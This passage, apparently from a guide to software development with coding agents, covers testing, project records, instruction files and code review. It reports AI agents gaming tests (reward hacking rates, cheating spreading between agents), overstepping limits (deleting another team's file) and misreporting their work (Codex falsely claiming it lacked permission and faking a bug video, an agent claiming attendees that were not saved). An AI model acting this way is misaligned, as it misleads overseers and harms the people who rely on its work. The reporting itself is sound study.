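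A safer course is to get the expected results from somewhere else, such as the secretary, a published standard or an older program.

### Code that passes without doing the job

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The stubs in the Bun port were a mild case, since the compiler accepted them even though the functions did nothing useful.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measured the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

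| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In these figures, Gray Swan counts agents that cross a boundary to reach their goal as well as agents that fool tests, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free some disk space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

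Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long project. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of tasks in daily work, it would have an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. At 4.1%, the designer could expect about eight cases. Actual rates in daily work may be quite different, and there is little direct evidence about them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can only report what they notice.

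Whether agents cheat on tests seems to depend heavily on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

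These experiments were designed to study cheating, so we can't infer much about an ordinary project from the percentages. But they suggest two precautions for a designer with several agents: hiding some tests from the agents, and removing any rejected cheat from the files that later agents will read.

### Luu's case for random testing in place of review

Luu argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that heavy random testing can be safer than human review, and that designers who have it can ship code no person has read. Many programmers would instead have people review the code more carefully.

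Luu's argument starts from a first decade of work at Centaur, a processor design company. Centaur did not review code by default and had almost no handwritten tests. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were testing the designs day and night. Roughly 80% of them generated and ran new random tests, and the rest reran tests that had once found a bug. By Luu's account, users ran into fewer than one significant bug a year. Luu guesses that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship bugs about a thousand times as often for their size. One person with agents can now produce more code than ten people could review, so Luu would put the effort into testing.

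Running new random tests each night is more likely to find a fault than repeating the same ones. Suppose a fault in the booking program appears in one random booking out of 1,000. A fixed set of 1,000 random bookings has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and if the set misses the fault once, it will miss it every night. With 1,000 new bookings each night, the chance of missing the fault for a week is about one in 1,100.

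That works only if the generator produces bookings that can trigger the fault and the test detects a wrong result. Agents do poorly at both. In Luu's Zstandard experiment, only 10 of the 160 agents told to use fuzzing generated random inputs with a realistic structure, and half of those found real bugs. Most of the others sent input that the program rejected at once. A fuzzer for the booking program needs to generate valid bookings that fall on clock changes, overlap a tournament or move after the cancellation deadline. Random letters in the date field are nearly useless. Luu says that a model can usually write a fuzzer that finds serious bugs within minutes, but that the model leaves obvious gaps unless someone who understands testing directs it.

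Centaur was also unusual in having as many test engineers as designers, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of all effort. A team that drops review without a similar investment in testing is not following Centaur's approach. Luu replies that a little random testing takes little effort and still finds bugs, and reports trying it successfully on every kind of software that sceptics said it would not suit. These are one experienced person's recollections and estimates, not results from a controlled comparison. Random tests also require someone to state the club's rules first.

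It seems reasonable to accept the case for random testing but to be more cautious about giving up review. Anthropic apparently uses both random testing and review. Boris Cherny, whom Willison (2026) quotes, lists daily fuzzing, many other tests, automated code reviews and security reviews among its safeguards for code that Claude writes.

Luu's experience also shows why the agent shouldn't be the only source of evidence. In 2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several plainly wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said it had written a test that confirmed it. Luu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. The agent falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from another browser set-up, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when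 Luu tried the same steps by hand, the bug did not appear where the agent had said it would. The agent had built an artificial environment that produced the failure.

Luu still asks agents for videos because agents file fewer false bug reports when they have to make one and other agents check both the video and the code that produced it.

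## Carrying project knowledge from one session to the next

A test suite carries some knowledge from one session to the next, because a later agent can run the same tests. But the agent can't tell from passing tests which tasks remain, where the fee code is, or why the coach's lessons have ten minutes between them. Somebody has to write these things down where the agent will read them.

### What a session loses

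A long session can lose information before it ends if the conversation outgrows the context window. Many harnesses then have the model replace the older part with a summary, which programmers call *compaction*. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI do this automatically once the text reaches a set number of tokens. Gemini CLI also has the model check the summary for missing information, which requires another call to the model.

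*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods, describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later, because the model has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what that will be.

*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary can be completely safe, because a summary is shorter than the original and two different histories can produce the same one. Suppose the secretary rules in one session that a junior member's bookings count towards a parent's limit, and in another that they don't. The summary of either session might be "Added the two-booking limit; all tests pass." An agent with only this summary can't tell which ruling applies. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the context window.

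*CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that even a mostly accurate summary is risky, because the model assumes it has everything and doesn't reopen the original files. The paper proposes keeping recent text word for word instead and discarding it after two compactions. With either method, a ruling that has to last six weeks should be saved in a file.

### Four kinds of record

The written knowledge of a project falls into four kinds, each with its own typical failure.

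| Record | Booking example | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules, which apply in every session | "Never send real email from a test." | The team changes its practice but not the rule |
| A map of the code | "Only `billing/fees.py` calculates fees." | Someone moves the code |
| A log of progress and remaining tasks | "Lessons: calendar done, reminder emails next." | An agent marks a task as done too early |
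| Decisions with their reasons | "A lesson counts as one booking, because members who take lessons must still be able to play." | Nobody writes down the reason |

The instruction file usually holds the standing rules and a short map, because the harness loads it in every session. The log and the decisions keep growing, so they fit better in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them.

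A full record of a decision covers more than the choice itself. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) divides the rationale for a change into components, including the need for the change, its goal, the constraints, the alternatives and the evidence that the solution works. For example, the designer chose to store an end time for each lesson and rejected the alternative of reserving two one-hour slots. An agent can work out much of the map by reading the code, but it can't recover a rejected alternative, because the code contains no trace of it.

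People most often omit the reasons for their instructions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents had no stated reason.

### A session that starts and ends with the records

In week five, the designer opens a new session and types "Do the next task." The harness loads the instruction file, which is 40 lines long and lists where the other records are. The session then goes like this:

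1. The agent opens the progress log. The calendar and the booking form already handle ninety-minute lessons, but the reminder emails still assume that every booking lasts an hour.
2. It runs the test suite before changing anything, to confirm that the program is in the state the log describes.
3. It uses the map to find the email code and reads the decisions about lessons.
4. It proposes a plan. The designer notices an open question, whether the coach should also get a reminder, and asks the secretary. The answer is no, because the coach already gets a printed list.
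5. The agent changes the emails and runs the tests.
6. It marks the task as done, adds the secretary's ruling and reason to the decisions, and adds a new task: the tournament email also has a fixed length of one hour.

The designer reads the changes to the records along with the changes to the code, and commits them together. If the designer later returns to an earlier commit, this also restores the records from that time.

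Now suppose that in week four the coach asked for ten minutes between lessons. The agent added the gap and a test for it, but nobody wrote down why the coach wanted it. In week six, parents complain that there are too few lessons on Saturdays, and the designer asks for one more. In a new session, the agent finds no recorded reason for the gap and proposes removing both the gap and its test. The designer has forgotten the conversation with the coach and approves. That Saturday every lesson starts late, because the coach needs ten minutes to move the ball machine from court one to court four.

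The test could only confirm that the gap existed. If the reason for the gap had been recorded, the agent could have proposed holding successive lessons on the same court, which would make the gap unnecessary. The reason would also make clear when the club can drop the rule, for example after buying a second ball machine.

### OpenAI's harness engineering project

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a product under the rule that no person would write any code. Codex wrote the application, its tests, documentation and tools, and even the first instruction file. Ryan Lopopolo, an OpenAI engineer, described the project in February 2026 in *Harness Engineering*, which has the same main title as the study of eleven systems mentioned earlier.

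After five months the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and tooling. The three engineers directing the agents had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

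Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and information. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository. Often people already knew the missing information. For example, agents couldn't follow a design the engineers had agreed on in Slack until someone put it in the repository.

The team first tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed:

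- The file took up so much of the context window that it crowded out the task, the code and the relevant documents.
- It presented everything as important, so agents fell back on copying whatever code was nearby.
- Its rules soon went out of date, people stopped maintaining it, and agents couldn't tell which rules still held.
- A program can't easily check one long text for gaps or outdated passages.

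The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents, and moved everything else to separate documents. One describes the main parts of the program and how they fit together. Design documents record the team's choices and whether anyone has verified them. Complex jobs have their own plans, with logs of progress and decisions, and the team keeps these plans after the work is finished. Another document grades each part of the product and lists its gaps.

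Programs check that the documents are current, properly linked and in the expected form. An agent also searches regularly for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check.

The agents also copied poor patterns already in the code. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up after them. The team then wrote down its principles and had agents check the code against them on a regular schedule.

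This account comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Lopopolo gives no count of faults and no comparison with a similar project organised differently, so it is hard to say how much the documents contributed. The report that the large file failed is perhaps the most believable part, since the team had no reason to invent it. Lopopolo also says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a program will hold up over years.

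### How well instruction files match the code

Few projects check their documents this thoroughly. Ghimire and Damian examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects and tested two kinds of claim about a program's architecture. A *path claim* names a file or folder, such as "reminder emails are in `mail/`". A *dependency rule* limits which parts of a program may use which other parts, such as "the calendar must not import anything from `billing/`".

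A program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the repository. It failed to find 5.3% of them. Many of these were not errors, because the text was giving an example or naming a file that the project generates later. After checking a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of all path claims were wrong. The figure for README files, which developers write for people, was 3.5%. Ghimire and Damian regard the two rates as similar.

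Dependency rules were much less reliable. A language model turned the written rules into a form that a program could test, and Ghimire reviewed each one. The code already violated 33 of 184 rules (18%) on the day someone added them to the file. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold.

In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The teams had apparently written down the design they wanted, which their code did not yet follow. One project banned a library of screen components that it was phasing out but still imported in 132 places.

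Path claims also stayed fairly accurate over time. Ghimire and Damian followed the claims for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6% of those that were initially correct went out of date. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The others were still wrong when the study ended, typically about two months after the path disappeared. A year-long project would presumably accumulate more outdated claims.

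Companies may maintain their files less carefully. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 company repositories and found that developers never changed 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after first committing them.

### Whether instruction files help agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. For 300 tasks from well-known Python projects, the agents generated the files themselves. They also collected 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written such files.

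| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated, less familiar projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, less familiar projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But an overview of the code did not help them reach the relevant files any sooner.

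Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three arrangements: no context file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of documents that the agent could open when needed. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, attempted up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, for a total of 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs in the three arrangements, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. These differences are small, but by Khatri's calculation, an experiment of this size would detect a real difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

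Khatri also looked at runs that had almost passed. The agents in these runs had usually designed or connected something badly, which no fact in an instruction file would have prevented. A file could still save time. When one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri found this effect only after the main analysis, and only for one agent on one project. Khatri also cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues in which an agent with an AGENTS.md file took less time and produced fewer tokens, so the evidence on whether these files reduce time and token use is mixed.

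Both experiments tested standing rules and maps on separate tasks with written descriptions. No run continued work that an earlier session had left half finished, so the results provide little evidence about progress logs or recorded decisions.

Facts that an agent can't find in the code matter a great deal. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) invented four software libraries and asked models to convert code from one version of a library to the next. In all 154 attempts where the prompt included neither the rules nor the code, the models met none of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included both, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. Models that lacked a fact often guessed instead of stopping, though some reported the problem every time. The secretary's rulings are also facts that an agent can't find in the code, unless someone has already built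 them into the program.

### When the record is out of date

An outdated record can do more harm than a missing one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

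Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, which broke the project's own tests in 17 of those runs. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which passes the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight so that malicious text in a file they read can't redirect them.

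Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

In their projects, however, the file was always the one out of date. The dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found broken were often goals, and the same sentence could do harm there. An agent that saw 132 imports of the unwanted library might reasonably add another. Ghimire and Damian advise marking such rules as goals, and a designer who adds Xu and Wu's sentence would need to do so.

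Mohammadi and colleagues also found that when a written standard conflicted with the code, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) report that agents chose the better code in 33% of decisions when they had no standard, but never when a standard prescribed worse code.

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied a milder kind of error, using three outdated lines from real instruction files. In 732 runs, two Claude models tried to fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the file they had.

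One of the lines gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They usually shortened the command's output in a way that hid the error, so the harness recorded a success although no tests had run. In 19 of its 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its fix with this command, which ran no tests. It noticed and recovered, but needed 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the line was correct. Removing the line didn't reduce the number of calls, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests.

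Two extra calls add little to one session, but they recur in every session that runs those tests and would total 400 over 200 sessions. Correcting one line would prevent them, but no agent made or suggested that correction in any of the 732 runs. Another outdated line, which gave the wrong location for some code, had no effect because none of the tasks required that code.

Outdated experience can mislead agents as well. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used services with incomplete documentation. They succeeded in 63% of tasks with no experience of the service and 100% with current experience, but only 23% when their experience came from an earlier version. One agent reported that it had created an event with two attendees, but the service had saved it with none.

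### A shared, versioned model of the project

The records described so far are separate texts, and nothing forces them to agree with each other. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose linking them in one model of the project that changes version by version, like the code. They write the state of a project at version *t* as

*S*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here *I* is what people have asked for, *C* is the model of what they have agreed, *A* is the code and other working files, and *E* is the evidence, such as test results. In the booking program, *I* might contain the coach's request for longer lessons. *C* would contain the decision that a lesson counts as one booking, with links to the code in *A* that applies it and the test result in *E* that supports it.

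An agent proposes each important change as a change to *C*, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The system then has to keep *C* and the code consistent. An accepted change to *C* leads to edits in the code. When someone edits the code directly, the system works out which agreements the edit might affect and marks old test results as out of date. Minor edits skip this process.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for a shared model with a request to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking the programs that use them. Three agents each interpret the word differently, and their changes pass their own tests but don't work together. A shared model would record one agreed meaning before any agent started.

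A program called Consensus Control implements part of this system. It stores the agreements, evidence and approvals, but can translate between the model and the code for only one simple change, replacing one Python import with another.

Ten experienced researchers and developers used the program on their own projects for three days. They said it helped them understand more clearly and quickly what agents had changed. All ten agreed that it made people's intentions and the evidence clearer than their usual way of working with Codex did. Four thought they made decisions faster, and none thought it took less mental effort.

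The same ten people also reviewed two short cases in each of three text formats: loose extracts from the sources, an organised ledger, and the ledger with the connections between records stated explicitly. They got 18 of 20 answers right with the extracts and all 20 with each of the other two formats. Both errors came from one person who had reasoned correctly but misunderstood a label.

The comparison therefore shows no real advantage for either structured format. The cases were already summarised and were too easy to reveal differences between the three formats, and nobody used the program's graphical display in this part of the study. The comparison also leaves open the harder question of whether a team would keep such a model accurate for months. An ordinary decision file with links to the code and tests would give the booking designer much of the benefit for less work.

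### How much to write down

One reason to write more down is that an agent can't use knowledge it has no access to. OpenAI's team kept moving more of its knowledge into the repository for this reason. Some evidence also comes from a study of code quality by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who looked at open-source projects whose first AI tools were coding agents. After adoption, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in projects without committed instructions for AI tools, and by 27% in projects with them. The researchers acknowledge that careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may not be the cause of the difference.

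In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, the files raised costs without a clear gain in success. This doesn't really conflict with OpenAI's experience, because its team stored a great deal but loaded only about 100 lines into every session. The amount loaded each time seems to matter more than the amount stored, although nobody has tested the two separately over a long project.

A reasonable standard for the always-loaded file is to include only what most sessions need and the agent can't quickly find in the code. The command that runs the tests and the ban on sending real email from a test belong there, but a description of every folder probably doesn't. A script can check that the paths in the file still exist. Correcting a wrong line is usually better than deleting it.

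Dated decisions can accumulate more safely in a separate file. If the club raises its booking limit, the rule "members may hold two bookings" becomes false, but the entry "On 3 June the secretary limited members to two bookings" stays true, as long as a later entry records the change.

The designer can also test the records by opening a new session, giving the model a small task and watching the commands it runs. If the model searches a folder that no longer exists, or asks a question the secretary answered last month, the designer can see which line to fix.

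## Reviewing the model's code and automating repeated corrections

An agent can read a decision and still write code that contradicts it. The designer could catch this by reading the code, but a model can write much more code than a person can read.

Suppose the agent adds 2,000 lines a day to the booking program, and the designer can carefully read 300 lines an hour for three hours a day. The designer reads 900 lines a day and leaves 1,100 unread. After six five-day weeks, the program has 60,000 lines, 33,000 of them unread. If a faster model writes 4,000 lines a day, the unread share rises from 55% to 78%, even though the designer reads as much as before.

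The accessibility system that Davis and colleagues studied grew by about 5,000 lines of production code a day, including weekends. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need almost 17 hours a day to read that code, not counting the tests or tools.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A reviewer who used to spend an hour a day reading code would now need eight hours to read the same share of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that part of the increase may be unnecessary code. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The eightfold figure may therefore overstate how much more work people got done, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. Kwa adds that code could become even more bloated if people no longer have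 time to read any of it.

### Where the time goes

That METR trial is the best-known measurement of how AI affects programmers' speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

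Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

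METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
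| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial probably understates the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other people refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

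METR therefore tried other methods. In a survey (2026), METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much time they saved, because people may spend the saved time on work that matters less. Kwa puts the average self-reported gain at about twofold. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave each participant a randomly assigned model and eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Fixing the task avoids the problem of people choosing their own, but the experiment compares two models and has no group working without AI. It also doesn't show how long people would spend reviewing code they have to maintain, because the task was a short job on one script.

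Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the changes developers submitted needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it.

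| Output after adopting agents | Chen and Stratton, whole firms | Demirer and colleagues, individual developers with agents on their own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +65% |
| Finished work | No clear change in completed tasks, and at most +12% | +20% in releases |

The firm-level figures are lower partly because they include employees who did not use the agents. Neither study assigned the tools at random, so firms or developers who adopted agents may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

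Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which finished software needs both code, *c*, and human effort, *h*, and extra code is a poor substitute for effort. A simplified version with equal weights, using their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, is

*Y* = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *c* and *h* both start at 1 and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output *Y* by 21%. Eight times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it no further. Output can rise beyond that only if people put in more effort or the software needs less of it.

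Kwa is more optimistic about research at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and each new line is worth as much as an old one, eight times as much code implies about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa thinks this estimate holds across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work, but others at METR disagree. The estimate is also for research output, which may depend less on review than released software does.

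Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suggest that code review was already under pressure in 2025. Dubach reports that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and that their review time rose by 91%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that by May 2026 Faros was following 22,000 developers, whose review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than the productivity gains. Faros has a commercial interest in these findings, but Chen and Stratton's independent analysis suggests the same pattern.

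### Four review policies

A designer who can't read everything needs a policy for what to read. The main options differ in the faults they tend to find.

| Policy | Usually catches | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | Odd or needless code that nobody would think to test for | Features the agent left out, and faults in long changes that a tired reader skims |
| Read by risk | Faults where a mistake would do the most harm | Harm from code that looked safe |
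| Have a second model review with fresh context | Slips and departures from the written specification | Misunderstandings that both models share, and rules nobody wrote down |
| Read almost nothing | Faults covered by tests and other automatic checks | Anything else, until a user complains |

Reading everything the model writes is still sensible for a small program. It also keeps the designer familiar with the code, which helps when something breaks. But the project can then move only as fast as the designer reads, and late in the day the designer may approve code after barely looking at it.

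The early adopters whom Ververs and colleagues studied reviewed riskier code more closely. In the booking program, the designer might read every change to fees, stored bookings and mass emails, glance at the calendar's layout, and skip the colours. Suppose a week's 10,000 new lines contain 20 serious faults, 14 of them in the 3,000 lines that handle money or stored data. The designer has time to read 4,500 lines and notices half the faults in them. They would find four or five faults on average by reading lines at random, but seven or eight by reading the risky 3,000 first and then 1,500 of the others.

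The gain depends on the designer judging the risk correctly. The two-booking limit looked like a harmless change to the booking form, yet it stopped the secretary from closing courts. A designer who ranked changes by which files were edited might have skipped reviewing it.

A reviewing model that starts in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code, is less likely to accept the first agent's reasons for a workaround. Bun's port and Abenhaïm's audits both relied on such reviewers. But if the secretary's ruling on junior members is missing from the written requirements, the reviewer can make the same wrong assumption as the first agent. The reviewer's verdict can also change from one run to the next.

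People may end up reading almost none of the model's code without deciding to. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 36% of agent users agreed that they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, while 47% disagreed. People who used AI more also tended to trust it more, though this may be because people use a tool more when they trust it. Still, a designer who has approved 50 good changes may well read the next one less carefully, even if it affects every member's fees.

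For the booking program, the best default seems to be deciding which code to read by how risky it is, with a second model as backup. That would not have been enough for the accessibility project, where reading even the risky part of 5,000 lines a day could take a full working day.

### Twelve weeks with almost no code reading

The professor in the study by Davis and colleagues read almost none of the code, because he wanted to find out whether a project could keep its quality without someone constantly inspecting what the agents wrote. Claude wrote the code, while he set the goals, the acceptance criteria and the overall design, and decided when to release.

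He started in March 2026 because US rules required large public universities to make course documents accessible by April. The government later extended the deadline by a year, and he spent the last weeks making the system more robust. By the end it could process one of his slide decks in about a minute, for about a dollar. The project cost roughly $60,000, including $50,000 for his salary and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions.

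During the work he wrote 88 field notes about failures, decisions and changes of method. The researchers sorted the notes by subject and compared them with the repository's history. The two largest groups were 35 notes about checks that detect failures and 20 about designs that prevent them. From these, Davis and colleagues describe a repeating process:

1. Agents produce code quickly, and something goes wrong.
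2. The human judges whether the failure is *local*, meaning a single defect, or *structural*, meaning that it points to a missing rule or a weakness in the design.
3. If it is local, an agent repairs it. If it is structural, the human also has the agents build a lasting check, or change the design so that the failure can't occur.
4. Later agents work under the new restriction, until another kind of failure appears.

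In the booking program, a reminder email that shows the wrong court number is probably a local failure, so the designer asks for a correction and a test. But suppose agents have now written separate fee calculations in three places, and two of them give the wrong price for a ninety-minute lesson. If the designer only corrected those two, the next agent could still write a fourth. The designer could instead add a check that rejects any fee arithmetic outside `billing/fees.py`, which would catch the mistake after an agent makes it. Or they could change the program so that every payment needs a `Fee` object that only that file can create, which would make the mistake much harder to write.

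The second step takes judgment because the same symptom can have either cause. One wrong price may be a typing error or the first sign that the program has no single place for prices. Davis and colleagues note that speed can help, because related failures that would normally appear far apart in time turned up close together. Claude did not suggest lasting fixes of this kind at first, but began to do so as examples accumulated in the code.

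#### Replacing a crew of reviewing agents

One structural failure involved the professor's rules about which parts of the system could use which others. At first he relied on agents to enforce these rules. He wrote them into the agents' instructions and sent an "agent audit crew" through the repository to look for violations.

The repository outgrew an agent's context window, so he divided it into zones and had the agents audit one zone at a time. The audits were expensive, their results varied, and the code kept drifting from the intended design.

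He decided that the underlying problem was that the design existed only in prose and in his head, where no program could use it. He therefore had the agents build a catalogue of the system's parts. Each entry named the folders that belonged to one zone, the kind of boundary around it and the checks that applied. An entry for the booking program might look like this:

`Zone(name="billing", folder="billing/", used_by=["bookings"], checks=["imports", "fee_arithmetic"])`

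With this entry, a short program can list every file that imports from `billing/` and reject any outside `bookings/`. The program needs no language model and gives the same answer each time. The professor first used his catalogue to tell the audit crew where to look. He then replaced the crew with such programs, one zone at a time.

The audit crew is also evidence that review by a second model can become harder to run as a system grows, when the project most needs it. Current models can take in more text at once, though, and the crew was checking rules that a program could express. A reviewing model is still useful for questions that no program can settle, such as whether an error message makes sense to a member.

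#### Giving agents the rules before they start

The checks also created extra work, because an agent began changing files without information about which ones applied. It wrote plausible code, failed a check, and used time and tokens on repairs. The professor had arranged the checks in stages, with light ones before each commit, more at each merge and the strictest before release. Faults that surfaced late were harder to repair because much of the context in which the agent had written the code was gone by then.

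The necessary information was already in the repository, but it was scattered among the catalogue, the checks and several documents. The professor added a step that ran before each task. It took the list of files a change was likely to touch, looked up their rules, and put only those into the agent's instructions.

For a change to the reminder emails, the booking designer could do the same with two lines: no test may send real email, and only `billing/fees.py` may calculate a price. The agent would not have to read the calendar rules, so its instructions would stay short.

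### Instructions and deterministic checks

An agent may ignore the rules in its instructions. In a *deterministic check*, a program such as a compiler or a linter (a tool that searches code for forbidden patterns) enforces a rule and gives the same result for the same code every time. The professor used both instructions and checks, as OpenAI's team did. His instructions made mistakes less frequent, and the checks kept many of the remaining mistakes out of the program.

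When agents commit code quickly, even a low rate of rule-breaking matters. If agents followed a written rule in 999 of every 1,000 commits, the accessibility project's 18,662 commits would still include about 19 violations. Stronger wording might halve that number. A check that catches every violation would reduce it to zero, as long as agents can't disable or edit the check.

If the tennis club's ban on sending real email from tests is only a line in the instruction file, it depends on each agent following it. The designer can enforce the ban by having a linter reject any test that uses the real mail program, but an agent might reach that program indirectly. It is safer to run the tests on a machine without the mail server's password, so that a test that tries to send real email fails and the club's 300 members don't receive it.

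When one safeguard let a failure through, the professor often added another. The largest set had 14 layers and dealt with mistakes that arose between the agent that assigned tasks and the agents that did them. By the end, the project had 577 custom checks, over 13,000 C# test methods and 90 fuzzing programs.

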